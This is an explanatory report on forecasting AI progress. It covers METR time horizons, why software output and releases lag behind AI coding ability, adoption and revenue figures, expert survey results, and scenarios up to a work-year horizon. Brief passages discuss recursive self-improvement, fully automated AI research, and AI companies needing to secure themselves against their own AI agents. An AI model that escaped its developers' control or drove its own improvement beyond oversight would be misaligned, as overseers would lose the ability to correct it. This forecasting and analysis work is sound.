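### Why output trails ability

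People still do some of the steps, and those steps limit the whole process. In software, a developer writes code, groups related changes into a "commit", and submits them to colleagues as a pull request. Once enough changes have been reviewed, the team publishes a release. AI has sped up the early steps far more than the last one.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the difference for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used Microsoft's internal records and public traces of AI use to find when each developer adopted an AI tool. Many developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

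| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Adding up each row gives the totals that people usually quote, about 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases. Comparing these totals slightly overstates the loss between commits and releases, because the figure for releases omits agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rose about 140 percent, still more than four times as much as releases.

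Some of the rise in commits may be because developers take up new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool, also made 23 percent more commits afterwards. On the other hand, the releases would not yet include software that takes a year to ship, and the study does not cover most companies' internal software.

Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them.

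To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. With a single stage and invented equal weights, it becomes

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is finished software, $X$ is code, and $H$ is the human effort of reviewing and shipping it. All three start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If $X$ doubles while $H$ stays the same, $Y$ rises by 21 percent. If $X$ grows tenfold, $Y$ rises by 26 percent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

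A firm can escape this ceiling by giving AI the human step too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-software company that did so. In June 2025 its technology chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, or 2.09 times as many. The preferred estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected all the company's developers in the same month.

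The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share they commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Human review therefore came under strain but did not cap the amount of merged code. The company accepted less thorough review, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, though reversals miss faults that take a long time to surface. He and colleagues counted merged changes but did not measure their value, so their result is compatible with Demirer's small rise in releases. A larger survey of reviewers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no sign that using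 AI for review removes the difficulty of handling the extra volume. Its evidence is correlational, and interviews suggest that overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

Firms may also have to reorganise before they gain much. In a conversation published by O'Reilly, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of factory electrification. Early factories ran everything from one large steam engine, and replacing that engine with electric power helped little. The large gains came after owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

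The company that He and colleagues studied had a much easier change to make. It paid for AI tools without limits on use, and its staff already worked with software. Even so, developers produced only about 12 percent more pull requests when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double their output. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

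It is unclear whether those nine months reflect learning or better models. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The effect on their commits declined at first and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model was responsible. In another study, He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the same release, because a made-up release date in August 2025 produced an equally large "effect". If better models drive the gains, the lag should shrink as horizons grow, but if firms have to learn, each new adopter will need months of practice however good the model is.

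Law, liability and trust slow delegation even where AI performs well. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) uses the example of health care, which makes up about a tenth of output in rich countries. AI can read many medical images accurately, but a hospital that wants to rely on it must deal with device regulation, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and licensing boards. Even if AI could complete longer tasks, it would still be unclear who is liable when it misses a tumour.

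### Decades or years

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion. They describe four stages through which a new method comes to affect society: developers invent the method, they turn it into products, early users work out what the products are good for, and firms, professions and laws adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of their argument, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

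Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. It also distinguishes access from use. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, yet almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day.

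AI's economic effect also looks small when estimated from hours of use. Narayanan's slides report that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, total output would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. These figures predate the agents of 2026 and are probably too low now, but newer estimates can still be made by multiplying the share of work hours by the productivity gain.

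Higher productivity does not always leave customers better off, either. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that if both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents for the same money, each has a reason to do so, and clients may end up paying as much as before.

People who expect faster diffusion point out that customers don't have to install new wiring or many new machines to use AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens cites Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison, in which generative AI reached 40 percent of US adults within two years while personal computers reached 20 percent within three. She argues that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such comparisons that trying a cheap chatbot is a much smaller step than buying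 a computer and learning to use it.

AI might also speed up its own adoption by preparing compliance documents and regulatory applications. AI Frontiers says adoption took 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation, but notes that neither technology could do this work. Agents that can complete longer tasks could also rewrite the old software in which He and colleagues found little gain. But these agents could not grant regulatory approval or make patients trust the results.

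The historical periods are therefore a poor guide to software companies, one of which doubled its measured throughput in ten months, but a better guide to hospitals and courts, where outsiders must agree to the change. A single figure for the lag would combine these two kinds of organization. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that traced most expert disagreement about long-run economic outcomes to different beliefs about the effects of very capable AI, and less of it to beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

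### Adoption, profits and revenue in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, with the question unchanged. In May, AI Frontiers put the share under 10 percent in most sectors but did not specify the survey question. Both figures can be right if a few sectors use AI heavily, or the lower one may come from an older question.

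If the rise from 18 to 22 percent continued along an S-shaped curve, the share of firms using AI would reach 50 percent in late 2029 and 90 percent around 2035. Two data points are too few to support such a curve with much confidence. The answers also don't distinguish firms that use AI to draft emails from those that give agents whole projects.

Large companies are further along in adopting agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. This is some evidence that profits lag behind the use of agents. It is weaker evidence about output, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, and because the question does not capture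 whether effects grew at firms that already reported one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but describes the evidence for whole economies as "early and mixed".

The AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of this. The figures below are annualised, meaning that they are a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year.

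| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company's finance chief |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | Company's finance chief |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources; unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source; unconfirmed |

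The first two rows come from Sherwood News' 2026 report of the finance chief's figures, and the August figure comes from The Business Times. Axios reported the $70 billion figure on 29 September, and Reuters reported the Anthropic figure on 17 August. The two OpenAI figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. If both were current when published, revenue grew by about 75 percent in under seven weeks. They may cover different periods or count different things.

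Even the unconfirmed totals come to only about $135 billion a year worldwide, less than half a percent of the US economy's roughly $30 trillion annual output. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, which can rise much faster than what they get from it. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same months, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. Customers may be paying for experiments that they will later cut back, or for work that pull requests do not measure.

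Rapid revenue growth is strong evidence that firms want AI, but weak evidence that AI has affected the wider economy. It matters more for forecasting the horizon, because the revenue helps pay for the next models.

### What the lag delays

For a forecast of economic effect, the lag simply adds to the date:

$$\text{date of effect} = \text{date of horizon} + \text{delay until usable} + \text{delay until effect}$$

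In the base case, the horizon reaches a work-month in spring 2027. Adding Naam's 18-month gap between tests and OpenAI's real work gives autumn 2028. A software company that then needed ten months to profit from the ability, like the one He and colleagues studied, would see the effect in summer 2029. An industry that took 20 years, as long as computerisation took, would see it in the late 2040s. If the horizon reached a work-month in 2029 instead of 2027, the delay would hardly matter to that industry but would lengthen the software company's wait by more than half.

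Slow adoption of AI, in hospitals for example, changes a forecast of the horizon if it leaves AI companies with too little money for computing power, but not by itself. If customers buy less than an AI company had planned, the company has less cash, and investors become less willing to make up the difference. The company then orders fewer chips or rents fewer machines, and its cloud providers build less. Once compute grows more slowly, each doubling of the horizon takes longer.

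Investors can make the cut much larger. Suppose an AI company spends $60 billion a year on compute, with $40 billion coming from revenue and $20 billion from investors, and plans for its revenue to triple.

| What happens next year | Compute budget | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples; investors pay as before | $140 billion | 2.3 times |
| Revenue only doubles; investors pay as before | $100 billion | 1.7 times |
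| Revenue only doubles; investors withdraw | $80 billion | 1.3 times |

In this hypothetical case, revenue that doubles within a year is still a serious disappointment. The danger is that revenue falls short of the plans companies have borrowed against, which can happen even while sales are growing quickly.

Weak demand for AI would probably take time to slow growth in the time horizon. Data centres take a long time to build, so much of the compute due in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. Companies can stop work on unfinished sites or give up rented machines, which would bring the slowdown forward. Weak demand could even help research for a while, because researchers could use chips that customers didn't need.

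Revenue cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long without a broad economic effect. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If the unconfirmed $135 billion for the two companies tripled every year, it would reach about $3.6 trillion in autumn 2029, or about 12 percent of current US output. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI were doing a large share of the economy's work. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, revenue growth must fall sharply before then, and investors would have to wait much longer or pay for less compute.

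Whether weak revenue delays a given horizon depends on how soon that horizon would otherwise arrive. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-year in spring 2028, probably before weak revenue has much effect on available compute. If it doubles every seven months, it does so in autumn 2029, which leaves more time for weak revenue to cause a delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption can slow AI progress for reasons other than money. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their claim as saying that each round of progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because developers learn from real use. It also gives the counter-argument that an AI system trained to a very high level at coding may acquire general skills, such as planning, and then need little feedback to improve at other work. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is most plausible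 for work like nursing or negotiation. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of METR's horizon, since developers can generate and check software tasks without waiting for customers.

### Why AI companies can move first

Research inside AI companies avoids most of these delays. The company that builds a model can use it months before any customer, without a sales process or a contract. Its researchers already know how to work with AI, and its managers can reorganise a team around a new model in weeks. Experiments on training data don't need a medical board's approval, and if one fails, the company usually loses only computing time. Programs can also check many of the results.

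Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which is only weak evidence of this advantage because the amount of code is a poor guide to results. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete and agents working alongside developers together raised the number of lines changed almost elevenfold but the number of releases by only 30 percent. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is better evidence that the company has turned AI's help into progress, because it concerns the finished models.

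AI companies still rely on people to choose most research directions and to notice when a promising result is wrong. A company may also hold back its own systems for safety reasons. But speeding up AI research doesn't require hospitals, courts or most other firms to change first, so it could happen while AI's effect on national output remained small.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their argument is stronger for deployment than for the length of tasks AI can complete. A company that automates its own research still needs chips, electricity and money from outside, but it can develop its next model before the rest of the economy has adopted the previous one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is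 more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

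## Expert surveys, prediction platforms and their record

The trends and models don't settle whether the doubling time will shorten, stay at 3.6 months or return to seven. Forecasters have to judge how likely each possibility is, and they can also allow for things outside every model, such as a new law or a flaw in the model itself. Lifland and Halstead did this in August when they chose later dates than their own simulations gave.

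Surveying more people doesn't produce more evidence about AI, because panelists look at the same METR chart as everyone else. A hundred similar answers may reflect little more than one reading of that chart. A median date also leaves out the assumptions behind it. But surveys show where informed people disagree, and they record dated numerical forecasts that others can later score.

### The panel of spring 2026

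The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel about AI every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. FRI also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", most of whom finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament.

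Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what the longest 80 percent horizon of any model on METR's tasks would be by the end of the year, and when a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks of 8 hours or more. The table below gives the median answers from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its last two columns give the doubling times those answers imply, starting from the 1.5 hours METR had measured when the survey opened.

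| Group | Best 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 80% success on 8-hour tasks | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7.1 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 6.9 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8.4 months | 85 to 93 months |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of December and close to the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Naam gives 4 hours for the same model, which would be above all three. The experts and superforecasters had in effect assumed METR's old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months, although they had recently been doubling about twice as fast. At one doubling every 3.6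 months, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 7.5 hours by the end of December.

The dates for 8-hour tasks also look late. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in September, and its 80 percent horizon was a tenth of that, or 4 hours, one more doubling would bring the latter to 8 hours. That would happen around the end of 2026 at the base-case pace, or in spring 2027 if doubling takes seven months. The median expert's date of 2030 would be right only if growth slowed drastically after 2026. Some panelists may have expected such a slowdown, for instance because money or chips would run short. Others may have read "8 hours or more" as including much longer tasks, which would be a far harder test.

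Bettors on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money, came closer on the doubling time. In early March, the odds in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* centred on just under four months. Bettors had been more cautious a month earlier, before METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. In *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, their odds then centred on about 20 hours, with only a 14 percent chance of more than 40. Both markets were small, so one or two confident traders could have moved them.

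### Dates for general AI

FRI's survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in the institute's post has a different test, which requires beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

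The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

These years leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the experts' overall probability reaches one half when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8). If the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057.

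Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, expect general AI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, the site's forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first "general AI system" (about 1,900). To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a conversation test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. To count as a general AI system, it has to pass a longer and harder conversation test, answer exam questions and solve programming problems at a high level, and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

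None of these dates is a horizon forecast. A system could reach a work-year horizon on METR's software tasks and still be unable to assemble a model car, or cost too much to meet FRI's definition. Poor performance in a single occupation would also delay FRI's date. The gap between 2032 and 2050 comes partly from the definitions and partly from who answered, so it doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree about the speed of progress.

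### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Forecasters may expect AI's economic effect to come late because they expect AI to progress slowly or because they expect the economy to be slow to use it. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to distinguish these two reasons. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the official text in March 2026 as Working Paper 2026-07. The bank does not edit its working papers, and the views in this one are those of the researchers.

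The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed it.

Each forecaster first predicted US economic growth without assuming a particular level of AI capability, then predicted it again for each of three levels in 2030. They also estimated the probability of each level. The descriptions of these levels cover research, creative work and robotics, but part of each resembles a time horizon.

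| Progress by 2030 | Freelance software work AI can do | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth, 2025 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | Better than all freelance software engineers | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

The moderate level requires AI to do this work as cheaply and reliably as people do, so a 50 percent horizon of a week on METR's tasks falls well short of it. The slow level is the lowest option, so respondents who expected even less progress still had to choose it.

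Weighting the three growth rates by their probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as the economists' ordinary forecast. The superforecasters were a little more sceptical about AI, assigning a 45 percent probability to slow progress and 12.6 percent to rapid progress. The next table gives each group's median growth forecasts.

| Group | 2025 to 2029 | 2025 to 2029, rapid AI | 2045 to 2049 | 2045 to 2049, rapid AI |
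|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Assuming rapid progress raises the economists' growth forecast for the 2040s by only one percentage point. Growth would still be slower than from 1951 to 1973, when the US economy grew by about 4 percent a year, but the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than in their ordinary forecast. The economists mostly attributed their caution to slow and uneven adoption. Even with rapid progress, they expected people to use generative AI in only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3 percent in 2024.

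Two invented pairs of economists show how the design separates the sources of disagreement. Anna and Ben both expect growth of 4 percent with rapid AI and 2 percent without it, but Anna puts the chance of rapid AI at 10 percent and Ben at 50 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 percent, and they disagree only about capability. Carla and David both put the chance at 20 percent and expect growth of 2 percent without rapid AI, but with it Carla expects 3 percent and David 7 percent. Their overall forecasts are also 2.2 and 3.0 percent, but they disagree only about conversion. A survey of overall growth forecasts alone could not distinguish the two pairs.

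Karger and colleagues apply the same idea to everyone's answers at once. If $Y$ is growth and $S$ is the scenario, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid S)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]\big)$$

The first term is the spread of growth rates within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Each term splits into the uncertainty in each person's forecast and the disagreement between people. For the economists' forecasts to 2029, the four shares are as follows.

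| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

About 98 percent of the part that comes from disagreement is therefore about how AI of a given ability would affect growth. Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress.

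The 98 percent is probably too high, though the correction looks modest. The calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because the researchers asked for a full range of growth rates only in the ordinary and rapid cases. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about conversion. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a 17 to 60 percent chance. With growth of 2.0 percent under slow progress and 2.6 percent under moderate progress, that range changes expected growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. The disagreement in the 16.1 percent cell is about three times as wide by the same measure.

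The sample is a bigger limit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out the people with the most extreme expectations, and that the historical growth figures shown to respondents may have anchored their answers. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent probability, while someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would put most of the probability on it. In a sample with many such people, differences over capability would explain more of the disagreement about growth. Among economists, though, agreeing on when AI will reach a work-month horizon would settle very little of that disagreement.

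### What earlier forecasts got wrong

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more, and that language models beat expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

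The spring 2026 panel seems to have erred in the same direction. Over the nine months to May, the superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and they now forecast an earlier date for 8-hour tasks than the experts do. Forecasts also vary widely within the panel. In a round on AI research, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of the hard problems in a programming benchmark by 2030, far above the median forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

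People who follow AI closely have predicted benchmark results better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions that 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
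| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

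They were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their worst errors were on revenue and public concern, which weren't benchmarks. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Some of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

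Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better or worse on these questions than those who expected them later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter, so a good record on short-term questions isn't enough to tell who is right about the 2030s.

### A horizon forecast withdrawn within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on training compute, came third among the 421. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she finds that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue.

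On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The best horizon measured by then was just under five hours. She made the forecast by extending the long-run trend and adding a little in case the recent, faster pace was real.

A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she withdrew the forecast. METR, where she had started working, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time. She distrusted that exact number, but the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them reliably. With ten months still to go, she no longer thought agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess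 was that they would succeed half the time at tasks of over 100 hours.

She also had a reason to expect growth to speed up at long task lengths. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide a month-long software project into pieces and work on them at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI system that can handle two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by delegating the parts to copies of itself. Its horizon would then rise very quickly, because METR measures tasks by how long one person would need alone. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months.

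Her January forecast now looks too low, since the second-hand figure of 40 hours for Astra is at the top of her range. But her February guess could turn out too high, because going from 40 hours in September to 100 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every three months. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours.

She also gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her this was high. After Opus 4.6 was released, she again thought the estimate was about right, though she still considered automation much more likely in the following three to five years.

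### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues filled *AI 2027* with measurable predictions, which lets them compare its pace with that of real events. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion by June. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, six months after publication instead of two, so by this measure events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

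Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, combined many such comparisons in February and found progress at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. They averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 percent, and taking the median gives 84 percent. The grade for METR's 80 percent horizon depends on which forecast is used. Measured horizons rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

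In July they raised the overall estimate to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Some of that rise may have come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a large miss. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by then, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent.

To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the scenario's calendar:

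$$\text{date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{months to the event in the scenario}}{\text{pace}}$$

At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, they expect an Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60 percent, Kokotajlo expects one in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario itself reaches an Automated Coder after about 20 months. On that basis, the August range of 70 to 90 percent would put the date between February and late summer 2027.

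Stretching the scenario's timeline assumes that only its speed is wrong. But *AI 2027* is controversial mainly for what happens in 2027, when AI takes over research and progress accelerates sharply. The earlier part mostly continues existing trends, so someone who rejected the later part could have predicted similar benchmark scores. Some of the other predictions for 2026 also failed. By August, for example, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not secured themselves against their own AI agents.

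Kokotajlo and Lifland have therefore mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, at least for 2025. Kokotajlo also did so in the survey of 421 people. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, his worst result was on RE-Bench, where he overestimated progress.

In February, AI's contribution to its own development was one of the measures that lagged behind Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they put the world ahead of the scenario on this measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that forecasters should have expected this because people inside the companies had long been warning of it. If METR's estimate holds up, Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted too late a date for the development on which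 the rest of their scenario depends.

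## The three scenarios computed from one starting point

Forecasts for the same target length are hard to compare because they often start from different horizons in different months. The calculations below all start from a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in mid-September 2026, so any difference between the results comes from the scenarios. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the 40 hours is the round, second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra and each scenario assumes a single growth rule, which real progress is unlikely to follow throughout.

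Naam also cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate relies on trends in earlier models, so it is not an independent measurement of Astra.

### The dates

| Scenario | Growth of the horizon | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
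| Base case | Doubles every 3.6 months | 7.4 (April 2027) | 20.3 (May 2028) |
| Return to the older pace | Doubles every 7 months | 14.4 (November 2027) | 39.5 (December 2029) |
| Recursive improvement | First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 15 percent less | 6.8 (April 2027) | 14.4 (November 2027) |
| Slow conversion, on tests | Doubles every 3.6 months | 7.4 (April 2027) | 20.3 (May 2028) |
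| Slow conversion, on real work | The same, but 33 times behind | 25.6 (November 2028) | 38.5 (November 2029) |

The last row adds 18 months to the test dates because a horizon takes that long to grow 33-fold at the base-case pace. Naam found the 33-fold gap at 80 percent success, so using it here assumes that the gap is equally wide at 50 percent and stays constant, although he thinks it is growing.

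OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check at 50 percent success. The curve fitted to its October results gave a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes on real research work. If that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a work-month in August 2028 and a work-year in September 2029, about two months earlier than in the table.

The recursive improvement scenario and the base case reach a work-month horizon only 18 days apart. A 12 percent error in the measured horizon would be enough to hide that difference. If METR measures a work-month horizon in April 2027, forecasters will have good reason to reject a return to seven-month doublings, but almost no evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

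The two scenarios reach a test horizon of one work-year six months apart. They can also be compared by the test horizon each would produce on a given date.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Base case | Recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2027 | 72 hours | 127 hours | 136 hours |
| Mid-September 2027 | 131 hours | 403 hours | 769 hours |
| Mid-March 2028 | 238 hours | 1,280 hours | about 14,800 hours |

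A year after the start, the horizon under recursive improvement is still less than twice the base-case horizon. If one model's result were as uncertain as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, it would not be enough to distinguish the two scenarios reliably. By March 2028 the recursive-improvement horizon is more than eleven times the base-case horizon, but at 14,800 hours it equals more than seven years of full-time work, and nobody can time people on tasks that long before then.

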